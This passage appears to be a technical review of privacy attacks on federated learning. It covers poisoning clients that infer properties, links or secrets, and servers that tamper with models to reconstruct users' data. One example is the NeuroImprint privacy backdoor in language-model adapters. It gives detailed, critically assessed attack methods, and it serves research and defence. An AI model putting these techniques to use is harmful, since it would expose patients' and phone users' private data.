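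A malicious client may want to know something more general, such as whether other hospitals have started treating patients with a certain disease. Melis and colleagues inferred whether people in training photographs wore glasses, and they also tested an active version of that attack. According to *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022), the active version uses multitask learning and requires only what a client can see. The malicious client trains its model to do the official task and to recognise the property of interest, which makes the shared model more likely to separate data with that property from data without it.

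Mahloujifar, Ghosh and Chase proved in *Property Inference from Poisoning* (2022) that, under certain conditions, poisoning pooled data can reveal how common any chosen property is. As a simplified example, suppose honest hospitals label all their patients under 30 as low-risk, and the attacker adds 100 patients under 30 labeled high-risk. A model that follows the majority will classify patients under 30 as low-risk if the honest data contain more than 100 of them and high-risk if they contain fewer. The attacker can find out which is true by querying the model about one patient under 30.

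Federated training data can also change over time, as phones record new text or hospitals admit new patients. *Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning* (2023) explains that this makes passive property inference harder, because the attacker doesn't know when the property will appear. The survey describes an attack by Wang and colleagues in which a client tries to find out whether and when the property appears. The client poisons the shared model to distort its decision boundary for data with the property. Honest clients' updates should then differ more clearly depending on whether their data has the property.

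None of these attacks alone identifies a client, though knowing when a property appeared could help. If signs of a rare disease appear in the shared model just after a specialist clinic joins, the attacker can guess that they came from the clinic's data.

### Filling in a missing attribute

In attribute inference, the attacker knows everything in one person's record except one sensitive value, which it tries to infer. *Active Attribute Inference Against Well-Generalized Models In Federated Learning* (Gomes, Mendes and Vilela, 2025) describes such an attack, but the attacker is the central server, not a client. The server tampers with the model it sends out, and secure aggregation prevents it from seeing individual updates.

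The server rigs a neuron so that its input depends on the target record and the missing value. The input is strongly positive if the target record has the attribute, slightly negative if it doesn't, and very negative for everyone else's records. The neuron uses a function whose slope is 1 for a positive input *z* and *a*·exp(*z*) for a negative one, where *a* is negative. With *a* = −1, the slopes might be as follows:

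| Record | Input to the neuron | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Target, has the attribute | 3 | 1 |
| Target, lacks the attribute | −0.1 | −0.90 |
| Anyone else's | −12 | −0.000006 |

The neuron's gradient is proportional to this slope, so when a client trains on the target record, the sign of the combined gradient reveals the missing value. The other records barely affect this gradient.

Gomes and colleagues tested the attack on CelebA photographs and on about 65,000 decisions by 93 Android users about app permissions. They scored it on a scale where 50% is guessing, counting only settings with at most 25% false positives. On the photographs, it scored around 80% or more on every attribute and above 90% on some, but only for records in the training data. On the permission data, it exceeded 70% for only a few attributes. The model trained on the photographs recovered its accuracy within a few rounds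 of further training, so later checks might not reveal the attack. However, a detector that looked for abnormal changes in the model's weights caught up to 100% of attacks and reduced their scores to the level of guessing.

The server can't tell from the combined gradient which client holds the record. But it often knows whose record it is, because it had to know nearly everything in the record beforehand. It therefore learns something sensitive about a particular person, even if it can't identify the hospital or phone that supplied the data. When each client is one person's phone and the record describes the phone's owner, knowing the person is practically the same as knowing the client.

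### Links between people

In graph data, the private information may be a connection, such as a family tie between two patients. A graph neural network computes its description of each node (here, a person) partly from the descriptions of linked nodes. In federated versions, each client holds part of the graph, and some links connect nodes held by different clients.

In *Poisoning-based Link Inference Attacks Against Federated Graph Neural Networks* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a malicious client looks for links between its own nodes and nodes outside its data. It picks one of its nodes, *u*, and records the model's predictions for a set of outside nodes. Then it poisons *u* for several rounds, by flipping its label or by gradient ascent, and measures how far those predictions move. If the prediction for node *v* moves by more than a threshold, the attacker concludes that *u* and *v*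 are linked. It sets the threshold by trying the attack on its own nodes, whose links it knows.

A linked node stands out because the poison spreads to it, whereas in membership inference a record stands out because honest training counteracts the poison. The poison's effect on linked nodes weakens with distance, so the attacker can also estimate whether two nodes are one, two or three links apart.

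One of the five clients was malicious. On Cora, a network of 2,708 scientific papers linked by citations, the results for one common type of graph network were:

| Attack | Server's rule | Share of reported neighbours that were correct | Share of true neighbours found |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkTeller, an earlier attack | Plain average | 76.9% | 84.8% |
| Label flipping | Plain average | 93.5% | 97.5% |
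| Gradient ascent | Plain average | 95.1% | 99.2% |
| Gradient ascent | FLTrust | 76.2% | 78.8% |

The attacker also had to get the distance right to be counted as correct. FLDetector reduced the first figure for gradient ascent to 70.0%. Yang and colleagues argue that filtering cannot undo all the damage, because the poison has spread through the graph in earlier rounds.

The model's training accuracy fell from about 95% to 71% during the attack and recovered only to 83–85% afterward. A consortium of five hospitals would probably notice this, but by then the attacker would already have learned what it wanted to know about the other clients' data.

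A successful attack links two nodes but doesn't reveal which client holds the second one. In Yang and colleagues' hospital example, the attacker could learn that its own patient has a relative treated elsewhere in the network, or that the patient also attends another hospital, without learning which hospital. That may still be a serious breach for the patient, because the attacker already knows who the patient is.

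## Can a poisoning client reconstruct other clients' data?

A client that tests for a record or a link must already suspect that it exists. Reconstruction is more ambitious because the attacker is trying to recover data it has never seen. Even an honest-but-curious client can sometimes recover other clients' sentences from the combined update, so the question is how much more a client can recover by poisoning.

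### Mislabelled fakes

Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz proposed an early attack of this kind in *Deep Models Under the GAN*. Suppose the victim holds handwritten 1s and 3s, while the attacker holds only 1s. Participants agree on the list of labels in advance, so the attacker knows that somebody has 3s. It also registers a label that nobody else uses, called "fake" here. Whenever its turn comes, the attacker does the following:

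1. It downloads the shared model and uses a copy as the discriminator of a GAN.
2. It trains a generator to produce images that this copy classifies as 3s.
3. It labels the generated images "fake" and trains the model on them, along with its own 1s.
4. It uploads the resulting change.

The first two steps are passive, and the last two are the poisoning. They teach the model to mistake the victim's real 3s for fakes, which the victim's training then has to correct. If the model gives a real 3 a probability of 0.95, the gradient for the correct class's output is −0.05 (the probability minus one). If the fakes bring the probability down to 0.55, the gradient is −0.45, nine times as large. The victim's next update therefore contains more information about how its real 3s differ from the imitations, and the generator improves by training against the corrected model.

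In one MNIST experiment, the victim held the digits 0 to 4 and the attacker held 5 to 9. Hitaj and colleagues compared the full poisoning attack with a passive version that never uploaded fakes. The full attack produced clearer 0s and 3s, though the evidence consists of example images. In another experiment, 40 honest participants each held photographs of one person, and an attacker with no data of its own generated a recognisable image of its chosen victim's face.

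Hitaj and colleagues say that the images resemble the training data but are not copies, because the generator learns only whether the model assigns an image to the class. The face experiment appears to reconstruct one user's data only because each class contained one person's images.

A typical member of a class can still be sensitive. If a client's records all came from cancer patients, the generator would invent patients who don't exist but who all have cancer. Record-level differential privacy doesn't prevent this, because it hides the contribution of a single record, not what the class looks like. The attack still worked with privacy budgets (ε) of 10 and 100 per parameter, which are so large that Hitaj and colleagues question whether they protect anything. With a budget of 0.01, the attack failed, but the shared model also failed to train.

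### What averaging does to the attack

Hitaj and colleagues tested a protocol in which participants take turns uploading changes, so the attacker's change enters the model in full. Under FedAvg with 20 equal clients, averaging would reduce that change to a twentieth of its size. Wang and colleagues argue that averaging makes the attacker's influence trivial, which may be why the attack failed to converge in their comparison. The attacker could compensate by scaling up its update, as in model replacement. Wang and colleagues also object that the attack's extra label changes the model's architecture, which the server would have to permit.

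*Privacy Attacks*, part of the documentation for the open-source package FederatedScope, provides an implementation that runs under FedAvg on FEMNIST. This makes the attack easier to reproduce, but it again recovers only class representatives.

Hitaj and colleagues' generator began to give good results once the shared model reached about 80% accuracy. A more recent attack depends instead on a model that has learned badly.

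### Keeping the model badly trained

*Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue et al., 2025) studies a "maliciously curious" client, which uses poisoning to aid gradient inversion. The client sends a poisoned update, such as an honest one with its sign reversed, and then runs gradient inversion on the combined update, which it obtains from successive shared models.

Poisoning is supposed to help because an accurate model produces small gradients on its training data, which leaves the attacker less to match. The theoretical support is an upper bound on the reconstruction error. If *x* is the true data and *x̂*ₜ the reconstruction in round *t*, the bound has the general form

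error(*x̂*ₜ, *x*) ≤ *U*ₜ

where the ceiling *U*ₜ depends on how far training has progressed. Yue and colleagues conclude that reconstruction may become harder as the model converges.

The proof covers a simpler protocol in which each client sends a single gradient per round and no client poisons the training. The claim that poisoning slows convergence and so increases leakage is a separate conjecture. The bound couldn't establish it, because a lower upper bound on the error doesn't imply a lower error. If poisoning reduced *U*ₜ from 0.6 to 0.4, an actual error of 0.30 could stay the same or even rise to 0.35.

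The case therefore rests on experiments. Ten clients trained small image classifiers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with the classes divided unevenly among them. Each client took five local steps per round with batches of 100 images, so nine honest clients would process up to 4,500 images between one shared model and the next. A passive attacker's error generally rose as training went on. Three kinds of poisoning slowed training and gave lower errors than the passive attack. Sign flipping gave the lowest error, and it cut accuracy on MNIST from 81.4% to 48.1%. But the benefit could be small. In one comparison on MNIST, planting a backdoor reduced the error by less than 5%, from 0.291 to 0.278.

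These results are consistent with the conjecture but don't isolate the cause, because poisoning changes the model's parameters in many ways besides leaving it poorly trained. A more direct test would compare the poisoned model with an unpoisoned one from an early round that also had 48% accuracy. If both gave the same reconstruction error, poor training would be enough to explain the results. A passive client could then reconstruct images just as well by saving the models from the first few rounds, and poisoning would only give the attacker more opportunities to do so.

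Factors other than model accuracy also affect reconstruction. Models for Fashion-MNIST were less accurate than those for MNIST, yet their reconstruction errors were usually higher, which Yue and colleagues attribute to the more complex images. Geiping and colleagues' tests showed that architecture matters too.

The tasks are also small, and the MNIST model performed poorly even without an attack, compared with the accuracy of about 98% in other experiments. A drop of 33 percentage points in accuracy would alert anyone monitoring the model.

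### When a defence lowers the error

Yue and colleagues also found that local differential-privacy noise or a robust aggregation rule sometimes lowered the attacker's error. The noise may do this by slowing training, which would support their explanation. Enough noise must eventually hide the images, so this finding doesn't show that noise generally increases leakage.

Robust aggregation could also help the attacker for a different reason. Averaging mixes the clients' data, whereas Krum uses a single client's update. If that client is honest, the attacker has far fewer images to separate, however well the model is trained. A lower error under a robust rule is therefore weak evidence for the conjecture, but it does show that a defence against poisoning won't necessarily protect clients' privacy.

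### Spoiling one class

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Private Training Data in Federated Learning from Clients*, avoid the large fall in accuracy with an attack called PGLC (Poisoning Gradient Leakage from Client), which makes the shared model fail on one target class but still classify everything else well. When an honest client then trains on an image from that class, the image's gradient is much larger than the rest.

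For example, ten clients with batches of 32 contribute 320 images to a round. If every image has a gradient of length 1, the target's gradient is just one of 320 equally large ones. But if poisoning raises the target's gradient to length 10, and the other 319 images, which the model classifies well, have gradients of length 0.01, the combined update mostly reflects the target. The other gradients add up to only 3.19 even if they all point the same way.

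The attack has three steps:

1. **Build a malicious model.** The attacker waits until the shared model has nearly converged, then raises the loss on examples of the target class and trains on other classes to repair the side effects. If it has no examples, it first extracts rough ones from the shared model. An attacker that knows the distribution of every class can instead train a model from scratch without the target class.
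2. **Move the shared model towards it.** Let *p* be the change that would turn the shared model into the malicious one, and *b* the average honest update of the attacker's own clients. Each malicious client sends *γp*/‖*p*‖ + *βb*. The attacker chooses *γ* and *β* to bring this close to the previous round's combined update, so that robust rules accept it.
3. **Invert every later round.** The attacker doesn't know when an honest client will use an image from the target class, so it has to try each combined update in turn.

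Wei, Zhang and colleagues tested PGLC with a ResNet-18 on three sets of photographs, usually with about 20% of clients malicious. The table compares PGLC's reconstruction quality, in decibels (higher is better), with that of three older inversion methods when a client runs them. All results are for ten clients, and the ranges for PGLC cover attackers with different amounts of knowledge.

| Dataset | Images per batch | Older methods | PGLC | Model accuracy, no attack | Model accuracy, PGLC |
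|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 32 | 5.1–5.9 | 10.2–11.1 | 69.8% | 62.0–70.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 32 | 6.0–7.0 | 12.7–14.0 | 51.2% | 47.3–53.1% |
| CalTech256 | 8 | 4.4–5.2 | 15.3–17.5 | 68.4% | 66.3–68.8% |

The older methods returned noise, while PGLC returned rough images with recognisable content. At 11 decibels, the typical error in a pixel is about 28% of the full range of brightness.

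In further tests with up to 51 clients, none of four robust aggregation rules, including Multi-Krum and Bulyan, reliably stopped the attack. Wei, Zhang and colleagues write that reconstruction quality exceeded 10 decibels and structural similarity exceeded 0.2 in every setting, but of the 45 reconstructions in their results, three fell below the first threshold and seven below the second. Some reconstructions scored higher with a robust rule than without one, much as Yue and colleagues found.

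The claim that PGLC leaves overall accuracy unaffected is also too strong. On CIFAR-100, an attacker that knew only some of the classes lowered accuracy by nearly eight percentage points. On CalTech256, accuracy fell from 68.1% to 46.6% under one combination of attacker and robust aggregation rule. The stealthier versions are hard to detect from overall accuracy because one class out of 100 accounts for only 1% of the test images. A server that measured accuracy for each class would probably notice the collapse in the targeted class.

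The main tests had only one target image in each combined update. With two or four, the attack still recovered images, but similar ones took on each other's features, particularly when one client held them all. Image quality also fell with larger batches and more clients.

In a test of differential privacy, ε = 10 cut reconstruction quality from 15.7 to 9.0 decibels and model accuracy from 48.8% to 25.0%. With ε = 1, quality fell to 4.4 decibels and the model did no better than guessing. Wei, Zhang and colleagues call this defence ineffective because some of the image's structure remained visible. But the reconstruction at ε = 1 scored lower in decibels than the noise that the older methods produced. The experiment is better evidence that ε = 1 makes the model useless than that the defence fails.

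PGLC needed at least 7.5% of clients to be malicious. That is one hospital in a group of ten, but about 490 phones in a Gboard round of 6,500.

### Secrets in a known template

An attacker can recover text more directly than other data, because language models can memorise unusual strings and repeat them when prompted. An attacker that knows how a record begins can enter that part and have the model complete it.

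Rashid, Dasu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering*, noticed that training on private strings such as card numbers mainly changes the feed-forward layers near the end of the model. The attacker saves every shared model it receives and looks for this pattern to find the rounds in which a victim took part, using invented private data as a guide. It then exaggerates the pattern in the saved models it selects, which strengthens their memorization of the private text.

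The passive version of the attack does this after training ends. In the active version, the client also blends its strengthened model *G*ₐ with its ordinary local model *G* and sends

*αG*ₐ + (1 − *α*)*G*

which keeps reminding the shared model of text it would otherwise forget. The passive attack reproduced up to 63% of the private strings exactly and the active one up to 71%, counting a string as recovered if it was among the model's three best continuations. Most of the leakage therefore required no poisoning. *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (2025) likewise considers a client that tries to recover other clients' text by tracking the shared model.

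Poisoning made a far larger difference to Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*. Suppose an honest client's data contain the sentence "SSN number for Alice is" followed by her US Social Security number. The attacker knows the wording but not the number. It writes the same sentence with many random numbers and trains its local model to find them unlikely, by minimising

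loss on ordinary data − *α* · (loss on the invented sentences)

Meanwhile, the honest client's training raises the probability that the model assigns to the true number. That number then has low loss while the alternatives have high loss, so the model tends to produce it when the attacker enters the beginning of the sentence.

Al Mamun and colleagues tested an attack in which one of ten clients was malicious and the server used FedAvg. All 10,000 of the malicious client's training examples were poisoned to target 100 secrets held by other clients. The researchers counted how many of these secrets the model would produce with a probability above 50%. Across nine language models, the share was 0% to 7% without the attack and 83% to 100% with it. A similar attack on three models that process both images and text recovered 86% to 100% of the secrets in medical forms, compared with 1% to 9% without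 the attack.

The average score on six standard benchmarks fell by at most 0.6 points in eight of the nine language models and by 3.8 points in the other, Llama 3.2, so benchmark tests would rarely expose the attack. However, the conditions favoured memorisation. Each client made ten passes over its data in each of 80 rounds, so the model could have trained on a secret 800 times. If a phone contributed to only one or two rounds, the model would have far less opportunity to memorise its owner's number.

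### Whose data is it?

These attacks, like the others by clients, don't reveal which client supplied the data. Rashid and colleagues' attacker also can't target a particular client unless the server cooperates, for instance by passing on that client's local models.

The recovered data may still identify a person. In Hitaj and colleagues' face experiment, the class was a single person, the victim. In Al Mamun and colleagues' example, the attacker asks for Alice's number by name, so it knows whose number it has obtained but not which client supplied it. If the clients are banks, she could be a customer of any of them, and if they are phones, the number may come from her own phone or from the phone of a relative she once sent it to.

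The strongest evidence that a poisoning client can reconstruct other clients' data therefore comes from experiments on short secrets in a known template, in a federation of about ten members who train together repeatedly. PGLC has recovered rough versions of photographs with about 50 clients, but it needed several of them to be malicious. None of these experiments shows a single phone among thousands recovering another user's data.

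## What can a server learn by altering the model it sends out?

A single phone has little influence on a model that thousands of phones train together, but the server decides what each phone receives. A malicious server can alter the model so that a phone's honest training copies private data into the update it sends back. This reverses the usual poisoning attack, in which a client corrupts its update to change the model. The phone under attack follows the protocol exactly and may never notice.

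In 2019, the active version of mGAN-AI gave one victim a separate copy of the model. From 2021, researchers designed parameters that make updates contain exact copies of training records.

### One neuron per record

Dividing a neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient recovers a record exactly only if no other record activates the neuron, so the server wants each neuron to respond to a single record. Suppose the client trains on the two pictures from the earlier example, (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.5), and a third, (0.3, 0.2, 0.9). The server has given the first layer the following weights, with all biases at zero:

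| Neuron | Weights | Sum for picture A (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) | Sum for picture B (0.8, 0.1, 0.5) | Sum for picture C (0.3, 0.2, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1, 1, −1 | 0.2 | −1.2 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 1, −1, −1 | −1.2 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 3 | −1, −1, 1 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

Suppose a user trains on a batch of three pictures, and the server has set the model's weights so that each of three first-layer neurons gets a positive weighted sum from only one picture, a different one for each neuron. Pictures that give a neuron a negative sum add nothing to its gradient, so each neuron's gradient comes from one picture. The server can then recover all three pictures exactly by dividing each neuron's weight gradients by its bias gradient. Averaging over the batch doesn't prevent this, because it divides both gradients by three and the factor cancels.

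A real server doesn't know the pictures in advance, so it can't choose weights this precisely. In *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021) instead use partly random weights, which they call trap weights. For each neuron, their server makes a random half of the weights negative. The other half are positive, with the same sizes in shuffled order, multiplied by a factor *s* just below 1. The negative weights slightly outweigh the positive ones, so each neuron stays inactive for most records, and different neurons respond to different records.

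The attack depends on choosing *s* well. These are the results for batches of 100 ImageNet photographs and 1,000 neurons:

| *s* | Neurons that any photograph activates | Photographs recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 4.3% | 4.9% |
| 0.99 | 65.5% | 45.7% |
| 0.995 | 99.9% | 5.5% |

If *s* is too low, few neurons respond to any photograph, and if it is too high, many photographs activate the same neuron and blend together. The server can tune *s* on a small sample of similar data or on records that leak from an unaltered model in the first round.

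Some records do leak without any tampering, because random weights sometimes isolate one by accident. Trap weights mainly increase this leakage:

| Data (batches of 100) | Recovered with random weights | Recovered with trap weights |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.0% | 54.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 25.5% | 54.0% |
| ImageNet | 21.8% | 45.7% |
| IMDB film reviews | 25.4% | 65.4% |

In a convolutional network, the first fully connected layer comes after the convolutional layers, so the server must also set those earlier layers to pass the picture through unaltered. Local training can undo this change. On ImageNet, the pictures that Boenisch and colleagues extracted from a convolutional network were almost perfect after one pass over the client's data but badly distorted after two. Fully connected networks leaked about as much after five passes as after one.

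### Sorting records by brightness

In *Robbing the Fed*, Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2021) insert an extra layer whose neurons all measure the same thing, such as a picture's average brightness, but with different cut-offs. Suppose three pictures have brightnesses of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and three neurons respond to anything brighter than 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The first neuron's gradients contain contributions from all three pictures, the second's from the two brighter ones, and the third's from only the brightest. If a picture contributes equally to every neuron it activates, subtracting the second neuron's gradients from the first's leaves only the darkest picture's contribution, and division then recovers the picture.

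Each gap between neighbouring cut-offs is a bin, and the server recovers any picture that is alone in its bin. It sets the cut-offs so that a picture is equally likely to fall into any bin, which requires a rough estimate of how brightness varies in the clients' data. With 128 bins in front of a ResNet-18, Fowl and colleagues recovered most of a batch of 64 ImageNet photographs almost perfectly. The average quality was 75.8 decibels, compared with 12.9 for an earlier gradient inversion attack on batches of only eight.

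The server can also try to recover just one picture. With a single narrow bin, which added about 1% to the model's parameters, the attack recovered a photograph of a minibus from an average over 16,384 pictures. The number plate was legible, and the researchers blanked it out before publication.

The inserted layer uses neurons more efficiently than trap weights do. When Boenisch and colleagues compared the two, the layer recovered as many pictures with about 150 to 400 bins as trap weights did with 1,000 neurons. But an extra layer of nearly identical rows is easier to notice than trap weights are.

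### Making one record drown out the rest

Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Fishing for User Data in Large-Batch Federated Learning via Gradient Magnification*, alter only the last layer of an ordinary classifier. To single out one class, the server sets the weights for all other classes to zero and gives those classes a large bias, so the model assigns the target class a probability near zero. Pictures of that class then produce large errors, while other pictures send almost no gradient to the earlier layers, because it would have to pass through the zeroed weights.

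If a batch contains several pictures of the target class, the server also picks one of the model's internal features and sets a cut-off. Only pictures below the cut-off now produce large errors. With *M* pictures of the class and a cut-off that each has a 1/*M* chance of falling below, the chance that exactly one does so is

*M* · (1/*M*) · (1 − 1/*M*)^(*M*−1) = (1 − 1/*M*)^(*M*−1)

The chance of isolating exactly one picture is 42% for a batch of four and never drops below 1/*e*, or about 37%, however large the batch. In a test on simulated phones with four such pictures each, the server isolated exactly one picture 39% of the time and none 35% of the time. The server first used other phones' updates to estimate how the feature varies, and then needed only one update from each victim.

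A hospital that joins every round is easier to attack, because the server can adjust the cut-off each time. The server first sets the cut-off at the average, then moves it each round to roughly halve the group until one picture remains. Isolating one picture out of 256 took about eight rounds on average, which matches log₂ 256 = 8.

Altering the model this way gives the server the gradient of a single picture, and the server still has to run gradient inversion to recover the picture. The best reconstruction from a batch of 32 reached only 17.4 decibels, up from 14.0 without the alteration.

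Wen and colleagues also point out that the attack isolates pictures with extreme feature values in far fewer rounds than typical ones. People from groups that are rare in the data are therefore the most exposed.

### Tying the data to a chosen client

If the server can read each client's update separately, it knows whose data any of these attacks has recovered. Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the updates. Trap weights then stop working well, because records from many clients activate the same neurons. Averaging over 20 batches cut recovery on MNIST from 54% to 2%. Inserted layers and gradient magnification can still extract pictures from the sum, but the server can't tell which client a picture came from unless its content, such as a legible number plate, happens to identify the owner.

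Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, restore the link by sending different models to different clients. The target gets the normal model. Everyone else gets one whose neurons can never activate, for instance because the weights are zero and the biases negative. Those clients train as instructed, but their gradients are zero, so the "sum" is the target's update alone:

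0 + 0 + … + *u*(target) + … + 0 = *u*(target)

The attack works without breaking the cryptography, regardless of the number of clients. Pasquini and colleagues also describe a less conspicuous version that alters only a few parameters, perhaps two out of millions. The server sets up the target's model so that these parameters receive a gradient only if the client's data have some property, such as containing a certain record. It sends the other clients models in which the same parameters never receive a gradient, so the sum shows whether the target's data have the property.

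With this trick, the server recovers an update that it still has to turn into data, but it can combine the trick with the other methods. Boenisch and colleagues calculate that sending trap weights to the target, instead of a randomly initialised model, would raise the share of exactly recovered CIFAR-10 pictures from 26% to 54%.

*LOKI* (2023) extends large-scale reconstruction to federated averaging with secure aggregation. The server sends different parameters to different clients, which keeps their contributions distinguishable after aggregation. The server can therefore tell which client a recovered picture came from, even if the senders' names are removed. In a stealthier version, all clients receive the same model, but the server recovers slightly fewer pictures.

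### A perfect membership test

A server that already has a record and wants to know whether a certain client holds it can get a far more reliable answer by altering the model. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Accurate Membership Inference by a Dishonest Central Server in Federated Learning*, build a small detector into the network. The server runs the target record through the earlier layers and notes a few of the resulting values, *η*₁ to *η*ₘ. The detector compares them with the values *a*₁ to *a*ₘ of each training record and outputs

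max(0, *ε* − Σ |*a*ᵢ − *η*ᵢ|)

With *ε* = 0.001, the output is 0.001 for the target and zero for a record that differs by 0.05 in even one value. A zero output produces no gradient in the detector, so training leaves *ε* unchanged unless the client holds the target.

The test made no errors in any of the main experiments when it used four values, which requires only nine neurons. These experiments involved up to 8,192 pictures per client and one round of contact. With one value, the test wrongly reported 88% of absent MNIST pictures as present. By comparison, the honest-but-curious server in Nasr and colleagues' tests was right 66% to 85% of the time. The rare errors in preliminary runs led Pichler and colleagues to discover duplicate pictures in CIFAR-100 and CelebA.

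Pichler and colleagues give the example of police asking a phone manufacturer to find out whose phone holds a photograph of a kidnapping victim. The attack needs the exact photograph and its label, so it might miss an edited or resized copy. It also makes the model useless as a classifier for that round, because the altered layers give the same output for almost every picture. They call the attack a proof of concept.

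### Privacy backdoors in language models

Language models are harder targets because clients usually train them with Adam or AdamW, optimisers that combine each gradient with earlier ones. This spoils the subtraction that the inserted-layer attack relies on. *From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) solves this by ensuring that each neuron learns from only one text during the client's whole training run, so there are no earlier gradients to mix in.

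The server plants the backdoor, which they call NeuroImprint, in an adapter, a small trainable module that it sends to clients for fine-tuning. The adapter sits beside the model's embedding layer and works as follows:

1. It compresses the vectors of all tokens in a text and joins them into one long vector.
2. It passes this to a layer of, say, 2,000 neurons. Each neuron responds only within its own narrow range, so most texts activate exactly one neuron, which stores the text in its update.
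3. It adds the same number to every entry of the token vectors. The model's next step is a normalisation that subtracts the average, which removes this number again. For instance, (1, 2, 6) and (6, 7, 11) both become (−2, −1, 3).

The third step is meant to keep the model's behaviour unchanged, and GPT-2's accuracy at sorting news articles stayed within about one percentage point of its normal level. But if the normalisation removed the adapter's output completely, that output couldn't affect the loss, and the adapter would receive no gradient to store. The cancellation must therefore be imperfect in practice. Llama and Qwen, for example, use a normalisation that doesn't subtract the average.

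In the main tests, ten clients each held 800 texts, and the server attacked one client. It bypassed secure aggregation by sending the other nine a version of the adapter that almost never activates, so the results could be tied to the chosen client. The attack recovered 59% to 79% of that client's texts, according to the abstract, though results for individual models and datasets ranged from 53% to 80%.

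The quality of the recovered text depended on the optimiser. With plain gradient descent, most recovered texts were nearly exact. With AdamW, the update reveals little more than the sign of each gradient, so the server has to guess the closest words. For example, a passage about a singer who "announced a hiatus from her music career" was recovered as "announced several hiatus beside hers music career". The meaning is still clear, and the server often recovers names and dates correctly.

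The attack also requires several conditions:

- **Similar text.** The server uses sample texts to set the neurons' ranges. When it prepared with general questions and attacked a client with medical ones, recovery fell to 25% in the worst case.
- **Enough neurons.** It needs more than twice as many neurons as the client has texts. For Llama 3.2, 2,000 neurons take up about 200 megabytes.
- **A single pass.** Each client went through its data once. A second pass would activate the same neurons again.
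- **A full-sized adapter.** The rest of the model can use LoRA, but the backdoor cannot, because LoRA's thin matrices lose too much detail.

Sami and colleagues' rigged adapters, described earlier, do work with LoRA, but they make the model useless for its official task. Shi and colleagues avoid that, but their attack needs a larger module with an unusual activation function, which a careful client might question.

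### Could a client notice?

An honest-but-curious server leaves no trace on the client's side, but an altered model is in the client's hands before any data leak. Several simple checks are possible:

| Check before or during training | What it can expose | How a server might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model have the expected layers? | Inserted layers, NeuroImprint's activation function | Use a suitable layer that the model already has |
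| Did other clients get the same model? | Model inconsistency, the main version of LOKI | Send everyone the same altered model |
| Are there repeated rows, blocks of zeros or filters that copy their input? | Inserted layers, gradient magnification, NeuroImprint | Train the alteration instead of writing it by hand |
| Does one record dominate the gradient? | Gradient magnification | Isolate many records at once |
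| Does the model perform badly on local data? | Pichler and colleagues' detector | Attack in the first round, when any model performs badly |

Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues recommend the second check against model inconsistency. It requires clients to compare models through a channel that the server doesn't control.

Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, argue that these attacks can't be both highly effective and well hidden, and so pose no serious threat in practice. They write that an inserted layer may not load, because standard software rejects or ignores parameters for layers that the client's model doesn't have. That protects clients who define the model themselves, but in a typical system the server also sends the training program, which could define the extra layer.

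Hand-made alterations tend to leave patterns. A measure called D-SNR shows how far one record dominates a batch by dividing the length of the largest gradient from any one record by the sum of the other lengths. Gradients of length 10, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a ratio of 33, while four equal ones give 0.33. Wang and Li found that the ratio became infinite under Wen and colleagues' attack but stayed close to zero under Fowl and colleagues', which doesn't rely on a dominant record. Wen and colleagues add that dominant records also occur in unaltered models, so a strict test would raise false alarms.

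Trap weights are harder to spot because, with *s* at 0.99, they look almost like ordinary random weights. Boenisch and colleagues argue that a client can't tell whether unusual weights came from tampering or from other people's data. This argument is weaker for convolutional networks, where filters that only copy the picture would stand out. An inserted layer can also behave normally for many rounds until the server activates it.

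*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2023) presents SEER, the most sophisticated of the disguised attacks. The server trains the model together with a secret decoder, so it doesn't need suspicious handwritten weights, and no record visibly dominates the gradient. Only the decoder can extract the hidden picture, which might be the darkest in the batch. Barring ties, every batch has exactly one darkest picture, so the 37% limit doesn't apply. SEER succeeded more than 90% of the time with batches of up to 512 pictures.

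Wang and Li reply that SEER depends on batch normalisation, which rescales each picture's internal values using the whole batch and so lets the model compare pictures. Many newer models normalise each picture separately. They add that several local training steps would overwrite the server's careful changes to the model. But the server often also chooses how clients train. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) presents an attack that recovers every record exactly from a batch of any size, and suggests that a server could set an extremely low learning rate so that local steps hardly change the model.

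Wang and Li also propose a general detector. Before real training, the client takes five practice steps on 128 of its own records and checks whether the statistics of the most vulnerable layers jump. The check took less than a second on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. In an unaltered ResNet-18, the detector's warning score stayed below 4,000, while Wen and colleagues' attack pushed it to nearly 100 billion. However, D-SNR already catches this attack easily, so this result is only weak evidence of how well the detector would handle SEER.

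Newer attacks also work under stricter limits. In *MAUI* (2025), clients send back gradients only for the final classification layers, and the server must choose parameters that an anomaly detector wouldn't flag. *No More Guessing* (2026) leaves the architecture unchanged and requires no sample data, only the range of possible input values. It still assumes that clients apply the parameters they receive without checking them, and that each sends a single gradient computed on all its data. Wang and Li's objection about local training therefore still matters.

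### Is a malicious server realistic?

Fowl and colleagues find it stranger to assume that a server is honest but curious than to assume that it would alter the model. They see no reason why an operator who wants private data and controls the model would stop at passive analysis. Wen and colleagues imagine a company that adopts federated learning to satisfy privacy law and then extracts the data anyway. The attacker could also be a rogue employee, an intruder, or someone who intercepts and changes the traffic between server and client.

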